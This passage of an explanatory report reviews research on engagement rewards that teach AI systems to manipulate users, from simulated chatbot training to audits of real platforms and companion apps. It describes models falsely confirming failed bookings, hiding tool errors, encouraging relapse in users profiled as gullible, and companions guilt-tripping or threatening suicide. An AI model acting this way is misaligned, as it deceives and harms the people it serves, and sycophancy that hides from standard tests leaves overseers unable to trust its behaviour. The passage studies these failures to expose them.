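In the *booking* setting, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but its software tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and dislikes being told about one. To avoid mentioning it, the trained model claimed that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. One couple got a cheerful confirmation of their anniversary dinner at a restaurant whose reservation system was down. This is deception as defined earlier, because the model caused a false belief that raised its reward.

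In the *advice* setting, simulated users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. One, an organ-transplant patient, is considering skipping a day of the medication that prevents rejection. If users go ahead, they enjoy the experience, and their good mood raises the ratings of later replies. The model learned to encourage users to go ahead and to leave out the risks.

The advice setting comes closest to the mechanism Kasirzadeh and Evans described, in which a system raises its reward by changing the user. A reply changes what the person does, which changes how they feel, which raises the next rating. In the therapy and political settings, the user doesn't have to change, because users already want agreement and the model learns to supply it. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "tampering" partly for this reason. Tampering alters what people want,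 usually in some lasting way, while feedback gaming exploits a flaw in how they already give ratings. Provoking users now to get more clicks later is therefore only part of the problem, since a system can also get better feedback without changing its users.

Some of what the model learned carried over to new situations. After training only on the advice setting, it also lied about bookings. Williams and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose significantly in those models too, although the researchers had tuned the training less for them.

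### Picking out the 2%

Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population, because people who confide in a therapy chatbot probably don't all want encouragement to relapse. Some users, called gameable, gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse, while the others gave high ratings to one that talked them out of it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

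In one example, two versions of a man called Mateo send a chatbot the same message, saying that he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and that he wants to stop. When the chatbot's notes describe him as independent, it praises his courage and offers to explore the causes of his anger. When the notes describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff are incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

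The reward explains this behaviour, because a policy can get the highest ratings from both groups only if it tells them apart and treats them differently.

In the 2% experiment, telling them apart was fairly easy. Each conversation came with a short profile, like the memory that some chatbots keep of past conversations, and the profiles of gameable users mentioned traits such as following suggestions without questioning them. That is not far from a label reading "vulnerable". Follow-up experiments replaced the label with other cues, this time with half the users gameable:

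| What set gameable users apart | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the profile (red instead of blue) | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the gullibility traits |
| No profile, but a clear difference in the opening message | Harmful behaviour, again faster |
| No profile, and only a subtle difference in the opening message | Trouble telling users apart in one turn, none in two |
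| Nothing at the start; only the user's later replies differed | Harm in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |

The favourite-colour result is the oddest. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have triggered caution left over from safety training, while a preference for red did not. The last row shows that targeting can go wrong, since one in five conversations with users who would have preferred honest advice turned harmful.

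These follow-ups don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from subtle cues. Suppose that encouraging a gameable user raises the rating by as much as encouraging anyone else lowers it. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, any hint that a particular user is gameable is enough. If only 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A written profile might easily be that informative, but a turn of phrase in an opening message probably isn't. So the 2% result applies best to products that keep detailed notes on their users.

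Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying, which bears on whether such a system has intent. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In rare cases the reasoning was openly sinister and included a plan to keep control over the user. To try to rule out any benign justification, the researchers wrote a user profile in which thousands of doctors are certain that methamphetamine will kill the user. One of the model's 20 replies to that user advised against taking it.

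The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the model produced arguments for advice that training had already rewarded. These arguments aren't good evidence of intent, since the researchers needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning at all, and they warn that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. The cause of the behaviour is much clearer. The model learned to treat two groups of users in opposite ways because they rated encouragement differently.

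### Two remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human judgements about which answers are safe or helpful. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then tried using GPT-4o-mini as a filter. Before each update, it read the conversations and removed any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. They tested four versions: a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the better features did not produce their combined benefits.

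In the booking setting, the filter backfired. In one example, a user wants a film festival pass but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring, and the booking tool returns an error. The original model reports a technical problem. The model trained on user ratings offers to book a $50 weekend pass that it made up. The model trained with the filter agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a trailer before committing to a whole weekend. This reply no longer lies about the booking, but it still doesn't tell the user that the tool failed, and it gives them a reason to drop the plan.

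The filter missed this even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues admit that they had expected it to do much better.

The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy and political settings. It identified and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline ones that remained were enough to teach the model to behave harmfully in general. A stricter filter might have removed those too, although the strict cut-off on the five-point scale was already meant to do that.

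Under both remedies, the goal of training was still to maximise users' ratings. The filter removed some ways of pleasing users, and training then favoured whichever remaining way worked best. A later section discusses changing the reward itself, which has its own difficulties.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics become more favourable when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity test gives the model unfinished sentences and counts how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three. Williams and colleagues report these results for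 the original model and some of the trained ones:

| Model | Sycophancy (quiz answers) | Sycophancy (comments on work) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety training mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The tests detected a change when every therapy user was gameable, but the model that targeted 2% of users and the model that lied about bookings both scored about the same as the original. The model with safety training mixed in scored as safer than the original, although it still encouraged people to harm themselves in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

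A quiz question doesn't include a profile of a trusting user who wants permission to gamble, so it never triggers the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden response that a model gives only to a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary training on ratings created one.

A better test would examine how the model responds to users like those in its training conversations. Judge models could spot the harm that way in the therapy and political settings, though they often missed the subtler nudges in the other two. But only the company has those conversations, so an outside auditor would have to guess which users to imitate, and the favourite-colour experiment suggests that the cue for harmful behaviour could be almost anything.

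### How much the simulation assumed

A model rated the replies in these experiments in place of real people, following instructions about what each type of user likes. Gameable users with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to endorse their overspending, and users making a booking disliked errors. In some settings, simulated users also hated replies that refused to engage with them, which puts the standard cautious answer at a disadvantage. The users' weakness is therefore an assumption, like the polarising effect in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. The experiments test whether the chatbot learns through training to find and exploit this weakness. The evidence that it does is good, because the chatbot began with safety training that discouraged such behaviour.

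Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, because real booking tools don't fail every time and harmful choices don't reliably make people happier. They say they wanted to show that manipulation *can* emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does in practice.

Some of these assumptions are more plausible than others. People can't accurately rate an error they can't see, so a false confirmation of a restaurant booking could plausibly earn good ratings from almost anyone until they discover the booking doesn't exist. The transplant patient who feels wonderful after skipping medication is a less convincing model of how people would rate such advice. The therapy setting assumes only that a small minority of users reward encouragement, and it would be surprising if no such minority existed.

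The reward in these experiments also came almost entirely from user ratings, whereas companies combine several signals. The result is therefore a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a commercial product. Other signals may not be enough to prevent the effect, though, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

Another limitation is that KTO can find better replies only by sampling what the model already tends to write, so the results probably understate how manipulative a trained model could become. Williams and colleagues expect stronger methods to find more effective manipulation, which seems likely. Their own attempt at longer conversations neither supports nor refutes this. When they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns.

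The main results therefore come from conversations of one or two turns. Unlike the feed in the earlier invented example, the model didn't need a longer horizon, because agreement earns a good rating immediately. In the booking setting, a longer horizon might even have discouraged lying. Lying would have been a poor strategy if the reward had included the couple's rating after they arrived at the restaurant and found they had no booking.

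In a related study reported by Williams and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training models on the approval of human evaluators led the models to mislead those evaluators on factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, because a model normally knows nothing about its evaluators and so can't tailor its deception to them. Their point about targeting is fair, but the way people rate code they are paid to check doesn't tell us much about how they would rate advice on whether to drink again.

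### Models that compete for an audience

Companies also use language models to write for large audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings. In the sales setting, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election setting, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. These increases occurred even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

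The social media result is the most relevant to engagement, and the most lopsided. Disinformation rose by 188.6%, to nearly three times its earlier level, while engagement rose modestly. We can't tell from the percentage alone how much of the output was false, because the starting amount may have been small. The rise in both measures also doesn't prove that the falsehoods produced the extra engagement. Training might have made the posts both more vivid and less accurate, and the vividness might have attracted users. If so, a platform could perhaps remove the falsehoods and keep most of the gain.

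El and Zou's results point to competition as another source of pressure. In the chatbot experiments, a rating depends on what one user thinks of one reply, but a message in a contest has to beat its rivals, so a seller or candidate who stays honest can lose to one who doesn't. A company might therefore keep using a reward it knows to be harmful because its competitors use it too.

Newer models have more elaborate safety training than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them across 1,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the model talked for four turns to a simulated user with particular vulnerabilities, and a judge model scored it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, distinctly worse than the other nine. These four and GPT-5.4,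 which had a lower manipulation score, were the five most capable models in the comparison, according to a public leaderboard.

The exception suggests that capable models don't have to be manipulative and that training choices matter. But *CogManip* tests finished models and doesn't repeat the training experiment. Each model also received a hidden instruction that set its main objective, so a high score may partly reflect the model following that instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed a good deal when Yue and colleagues altered it.

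Yue and colleagues found kinds of manipulation consistent with what Williams and colleagues saw after filtering. In 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied a fact or insisted on a falsehood when challenged. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, and vagueness and subtle reframing appeared fairly often. Yue and colleagues think that standard safety training penalises blatant tactics but leaves subtler ones in place.

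### Do the tactics work on people?

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, or may simply respond differently. *CogManip* reports a strong negative correlation, about −0.89, between a model's manipulation score and the simulated user's ability to maintain independent judgement. But versions of GPT-4o both played the user and did the scoring, so the correlation may partly reflect how GPT-4o models manipulation.

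*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone rated their belief again and could act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money.

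Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or make things up. The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and was able to change both people's beliefs and their behaviour. The effects differed between countries and topics, so a reassuring result about finance in one country may be weak evidence about health in another.

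Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations with more manipulative tactics did not consistently change people more. They counted any change of belief as a success, including one that came from a good argument. So the experiments show that a model with a hidden goal can influence people, but not that it does so through manipulative tactics.

A smaller study reached a similar result with everyday advice. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing or overwork. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive to serve its owner, for example by making the user more dependent on it. In others, the hidden aim was to benefit the user. Shen and colleagues scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or assessing persuasion, but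 none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models' direct predictions of that movement correlated with it only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), people who talked to a system with a hidden manipulative aim shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The system was almost as effective with the hidden aim alone as when it was also given explicit psychological strategies.

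These findings suggest that filters offer limited protection. A filter removes text that looks manipulative, but training on ratings favours any text that earns high ratings. If the two kinds of text overlap only loosely, a filter can remove much of the crude manipulation and leave the effective kind in place, which is roughly what happened in the booking setting.

It is less clear how much a chatbot gains with real people by tailoring its messages to each of them. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study that found personalised persuasion had only small benefits and the number of facts in a message mattered more, and another that found large benefits from matching messages to a person's psychological profile. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users identified those who wanted agreement and agreed with them, a cruder method that could work even if personalised arguments add little.

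None of these experiments with people trained a model on the participants' reactions. The tactics came from the researchers' instructions or the model's existing behaviour. A system that learns from ratings instead keeps whatever has worked best on its users so far. A direct test would require repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's ratings and checking whether it had begun to mislead them. Williams and colleagues decided against this because of the cost and possible ethical problems. Some companion apps already retrain their chatbots on users' ratings as part of their business.

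## What has been observed on platforms in use

In a simulation, researchers can choose the reward, the users and the training method. Outsiders studying a commercial service usually see only how the system behaves, and often only a sample of that. Few published cases from real platforms meet all three conditions needed to count as evidence that engagement rewards teach systems to manipulate people. Engagement must have been the reward, the system must have treated its users worse as a result, and the change must have come from learning rather than a designer's decision.

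### YouTube's extra watch time

YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender clearly meets the first condition. Chen and colleagues improved it through a series of live experiments, each comparing the viewing time of users given a new version with that of users who still had the old one. The largest gain was 0.85%, or about half a minute per hour of viewing.

Both versions in that experiment planned ahead and had the same reward, so this gain does not show the effect of planning further ahead. The old version had concentrated on finding the single best video, although viewers see a whole page at once, and the new version was better at filling the rest of the page. People who had the new version watched 0.16% fewer videos but watched for longer. The recommender was only one of many models that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations.

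An earlier experiment in the series corrected the recommender's bias towards videos it had already shown often. The share of nominations from outside the most popular videos nearly tripled. Viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more. That may be right, but the number of videos watched is itself a measure of engagement, and a feed that exploited its viewers could produce the same increase.

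Another YouTube experiment is a better test of whether looking further ahead increases engagement. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) estimated how much long-term engagement each video on a page would bring. On the YouTube homepage, they report, this method produced significantly more engagement than a recommender that predicted only immediate responses. So looking ahead does seem to increase engagement on a real platform. But such a system could do this by probing a user's interests or improving satisfaction, as the paper mentions, or by changing the user's tastes, and we can't tell from total engagement which of these happened.

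The provoke-then-profit strategy from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would also be hard to learn in practice, because commercial recommenders learn mostly from logs of what earlier systems showed people. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) still learns this way. If no earlier system ever showed left-wing users a long run of right-wing articles, the logs contain little evidence that doing so would increase engagement.

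YouTube's published experiments show that a platform has trained a recommender on accumulated engagement and gained from it, but they don't show whether viewers were worse off.

### Angrier tweets than users wanted

Outside researchers studying a feed have to separate the effect of the ranking from users' own choices. Researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos, but later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit of Twitter with this problem in mind, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

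In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its slant and hostility.

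The table gives the main differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each rating varied within the chronological feed. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
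| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, and political tweets were where the ranking had amplified anger the most. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the ranked feed was holding people's attention partly with political tweets that they said they didn't want.

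The ranking made readers feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make them happier and less angry, because they reasonably assumed that a platform wants people to leave in a good mood and come back.

This case meets the first condition, since the ranking was built on predictions of ten kinds of engagement. It meets the second for political tweets if we trust what people say they want, though some may enjoy arguments more than they admit. The third condition is harder to judge. A model learned which tweets would draw reactions, but staff decided how much weight each reaction got, and a large weight on replies could favour angry tweets even if nobody wanted them. The most natural reading is that the model learned to exploit people's reactions under a reward that its designers had chosen carelessly. But it had learned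 only to predict the next reaction, so the audit contains no evidence of a strategy for changing users to profit from them later.

The result also has limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit took a single snapshot of each feed, and X has since rebuilt its ranker. Chronological feeds aren't a perfectly neutral comparison, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

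### Little sign of lasting changes in attitude

Guess and colleagues (2023), whose work Milli and colleagues summarise, tested whether months of ranking on Facebook and Instagram make people more hostile to their political opponents, as might be expected if ranking makes people feel worse about them tweet by tweet. They measured *affective polarisation*, meaning how much people dislike the other political side, between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms. Milli and colleagues cite several other studies that also did not find long-term changes in belief.

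The two results are compatible. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a particular tweet, and that feeling may fade by the evening. Guess and colleagues asked about a general attitude, which has many causes other than the feed and had probably been forming for years.

Ranking evidently has a large effect on how much people use a platform, even where researchers can't detect an effect on what they think. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that drastic changes, such as switching people to a chronological feed or having them leave Facebook, reduced use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%.

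These experiments weaken the polarisation version of the argument. If real feeds hardly change people's partisanship, the strategy that the simulated feed learned may add little engagement in practice, although even a tiny change can add more over a long enough period. Anyone who claims that feeds polarise their users on purpose, or as if on purpose, still has to account for these results.

Experiments on individual users also miss how ranking changes what people post. When researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, everybody else stays on the old one. If the old feed's ranking rewards angry posts, people learn to write them, and those posts reach the chronological feed too. Because both groups are exposed to the change, comparing them can't reveal it.

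### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms provides rare evidence of how a feed changes after someone intervenes in it. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For about a week in spring 2022, its ranking software gave these videos extra points between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The extra points stopped once a user had received one boosted video.

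Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended.

Only about 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those it reached must have been much larger than the average across the group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use among the people reached rose by 93%. That percentage probably exaggerates the change, because the baseline is an average that includes many people who were never on the app at night, while anyone who saw the video because of the boost was already awake and scrolling.

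The mix of videos in users' feeds changed too. Games made up about 4% of the control group's recommendations, and their share was nearly 4% higher in relative terms in the treatment group, both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books, cars and news fell. The categories that gained were generally those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity entertainment before the campaign.

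Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had previously shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders made it show them more, they responded, and the system updated its estimates of their preferences. A bandit algorithm's experiments could have the same effect, but here staff caused the experiment, and for the opposite purpose.

This is an inference, because nobody outside the platform could inspect what the recommender had learned. Luo and colleagues consider whether the reminders had instead worked as advertisements for celebrity content, but point to the lasting change in what the system recommended, which advertising alone would not obviously produce. Users also became more likely to play the videos they were shown in almost every category, which could mean either that the recommendations had improved or that users had become keener. People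 who had started staying up later may also have received more of whatever the platform recommends at night, because its scores take the time of day into account. The change in the feed might therefore be partly a result of the extra use rather than its cause.

If the inference is right, the system learned to work against a campaign to get people to sleep, because its reward was a weighted sum of predicted viewing, likes and shares. It is less clear whether this counts as manipulation. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and content, and people may have enjoyed the videos. They may also have regretted watching them the next morning, but the experiment did not measure regret.

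### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because users' ratings were part of the reward and the model's flattery arose through training. OpenAI describes the flattery as unintended.

OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, but the update also aimed to make better use of the chatbot's memory and of more recent data, and each change had looked helpful on its own. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of the model trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

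Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to launch tested for sycophancy. Early users also reacted favourably in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Some expert testers had said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead, and later called this the wrong decision. The models that Williams and colleagues trained in simulation had also passed standard tests. The episode supports one of their assumptions, that ordinary people will give good ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, at least for a while.

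Chai, a company whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, had published a more direct form of engagement training two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to predict how engaging a reply would be, using labels derived automatically from users' reactions in earlier conversations. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but it wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one that the second model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%.

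Engagement was clearly the reward here, and a model clearly learned to increase it. But Irvine and colleagues evaluated the method by how long people talked and whether they returned, not by how the replies had changed. The chosen replies may have been funnier or more coherent, which would have been an improvement for a small model of that period. They may also have been clingier or more sexual. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence that selecting for engagement increases it, but almost no evidence about whether it does so through manipulation. A sample of the chosen and rejected replies would have been much more informative.

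### Saying goodbye to a companion

Researchers who study companion apps from outside can see plenty of troubling behaviour, but they usually can't see how the chatbot was trained.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye. They collected 1,200 farewells from six popular apps and found that roughly four in ten received a manipulative reply. The chatbot might say that the user was leaving too soon, make them feel guilty, or hint at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellbeing app, did none of this, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

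The researchers then tested the manipulative farewells in experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States. Some produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye, though from a small baseline, because most people who say goodbye to a chatbot and get a polite answer presumably leave. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. They also noticed some of the tactics, especially the needy and coercive ones, and said they were more likely to abandon the app.

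These experiments are better evidence that a tactic works than most studies of persuasion by chatbots, in which manipulative language did not reliably persuade people more. This may be because keeping someone in a conversation for another minute, which is what an engagement reward measures, is easier than changing their mind about a policy.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) found more extreme examples. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

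Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to their users. The companies certainly have a motive, but interviews and chat logs can't establish design. Someone may have instructed the companion to be needy. Training on engagement may have favoured needy replies. Or the model may simply have picked up the suicide threat from fiction, where lovers say such things quite often. The user would see the same message in all three cases. The sample also can't show how common such messages are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had written publicly about their relationships.

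Other features are plainly the work of designers. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the interfaces of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, following a script from first opening each app to cancelling a subscription. They looked for *dark patterns*, interfaces that steer people's choices or manipulate information to benefit the company at the user's expense. All five apps had a substantial number. The researchers counted 87 instances in the category of misleading, hidden or delayed information alone. Linky sets its users daily tasks and includes slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggests another character each time a user closes a chat.

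Some manipulative features are designed by people rather than learned by a chatbot. A clear example is the standard dialogue box that Character.AI showed people who tried to delete their accounts, which warned them that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, quotes the message at the start.

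Shen, Huang and colleagues trace much of the dependence that people described to how easily a chatbot gives them exactly what they want, more than to such features. They distinguish people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion and people who can't stop asking questions. Heavy use of this kind can do harm without any trick to keep people there, and some of it would presumably remain if a company removed every dark pattern.

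### Varying the warmth of a chatbot

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial companion, but they can build a chatbot and vary the suspect behaviour directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion or personal disclosures. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal (−1) to extremely warm (+1), by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction.

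In the main experiment, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more.

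People with the warmer versions, however, were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between *liking* something and *wanting* it, which researchers also see in addiction. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The team estimates that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

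Using the warm chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing compared with using the cold one.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Training a system to maximise users' ratings would therefore push it towards 0.5 rather than the highest setting. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, and found that models had been getting warmer since 2023. One would expect this trend whether companies were training on users' approval or had decided that people prefer a friendly chatbot.

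The researchers set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so the experiment does not show a chatbot learning to manipulate people. The length and number of sessions were also largely fixed, so it measured how engaging people said the chatbot was rather than how much they used it. It mainly shows that real people end up liking a warm chatbot less than their early reactions suggest, while their attachment to it keeps growing. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations is relying on those early reactions.

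### Which cases involve learning

The cases leave different conditions open:

| Case | Was engagement the reward? | Did it treat users worse? | Learned or designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's recommender | Yes | Not measured | Learned, with no evidence of manipulation |
| Twitter's ranking in 2023 | Yes | Yes, for political tweets | Learned predictions, weights set by staff |
| Sleep reminders | Yes | More late-night use | Probably learned |
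| GPT-4o update | Partly, through ratings | Yes | Learned |
| Chai's selection of replies | Yes | Not measured | Learned, but possibly harmless |
| Companions that resist a goodbye | Unknown | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Slot machines, account-deletion warning | No learning needed | Yes | Designed |

The GPT-4o update is the strongest evidence of learned manipulation on a service in use, and Twitter's ranking is considerably weaker evidence. Both systems exploited reactions that people already had, as in most of Williams and colleagues' chatbot experiments. Neither changed its users in order to get a better response from them later. The evidence for that longer strategy still comes from simulations, though it would also be the hardest kind of manipulation to detect from outside.

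### Selection by A/B test

The distinction between learned and designed manipulation is less clear than it appears in the table, because companies test what their designers make. After an A/B test, the company usually keeps whichever version did better on its chosen measure. Repeated often enough, this works like training on a reward, with the company as the learner.

Suppose a company tests 100 changes to its app in a year. Ninety are ordinary improvements, and a tenth of those increase engagement. The other ten exploit some weakness in users, and half of those increase engagement. If the company keeps every change that increases engagement, it keeps nine ordinary changes and five exploitative ones. The exploitative share rises from 10% of the changes tested to 36% of those kept. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each designer may have thought their own idea was harmless fun.

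The example depends on exploitative changes succeeding more often than others. The farewell experiments suggest that this can happen, though not everywhere. A designer who tested five goodbye messages for a companion, one of them a guilt trip, could easily find that the guilt trip performed best. A company could also keep features like infinite scroll and autoplay, which appear in regulators' findings against TikTok and Meta, because they did well in such tests, without any model learning anything.

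Large platforms can select for very small effects in this way. Chen and colleagues detected a 0.07% change in viewing time, about two and a half seconds per hour. No viewer would notice a trick with an effect that small, and outside researchers are unlikely to find it, but a company with enough users can measure the effect and keep the trick.

The tests are also usually short. YouTube's ran for days, and a company that compared the warm and cold chatbots for only one session would have seen the 11-point advantage but missed its decline. If a manipulative feature drives people away after three months, a five-day test will show only the early gain. This is one reason for companies to track retention over longer periods, although a feature that makes people dependent can also do well in a long test.

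A feature can also raise average use through its effect on a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose all users start with the same amount of use, and a feature doubles the time spent by the most vulnerable 2% but slightly annoys everybody else, who spend 1% less time on the app. Total use rises by about 1%, so the feature wins the A/B test even though 98% of users now use the app less. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained had to learn to recognise its vulnerable users, but an A/B test doesn't need to identify anyone, because the people susceptible to a feature respond to it and the rest mostly carry on as before.

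A feature that survives in this way persists because it increases engagement, as a learned habit does. That can be true even of Character.AI's deletion message, which some employee must have written. Finding out would require the company's records of which alternatives it tried and why it dropped them.

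## When manipulation stops paying, and whether the reward can be changed

Manipulation that persists because it earns reward should fade once it stops earning any. In the ten-post example, it takes surprisingly little to remove that reward. The feed got 6.6 clicks by provoking the user and 5.0 by leaving them alone. Provoking the user was better for the feed only because the changed user stayed to the end, the feed lost nothing by changing them, and their clicks counted as much as any others.

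Suppose that the user, once changed, leaves for good with probability 10% after each later post. Provoking them then brings in an expected

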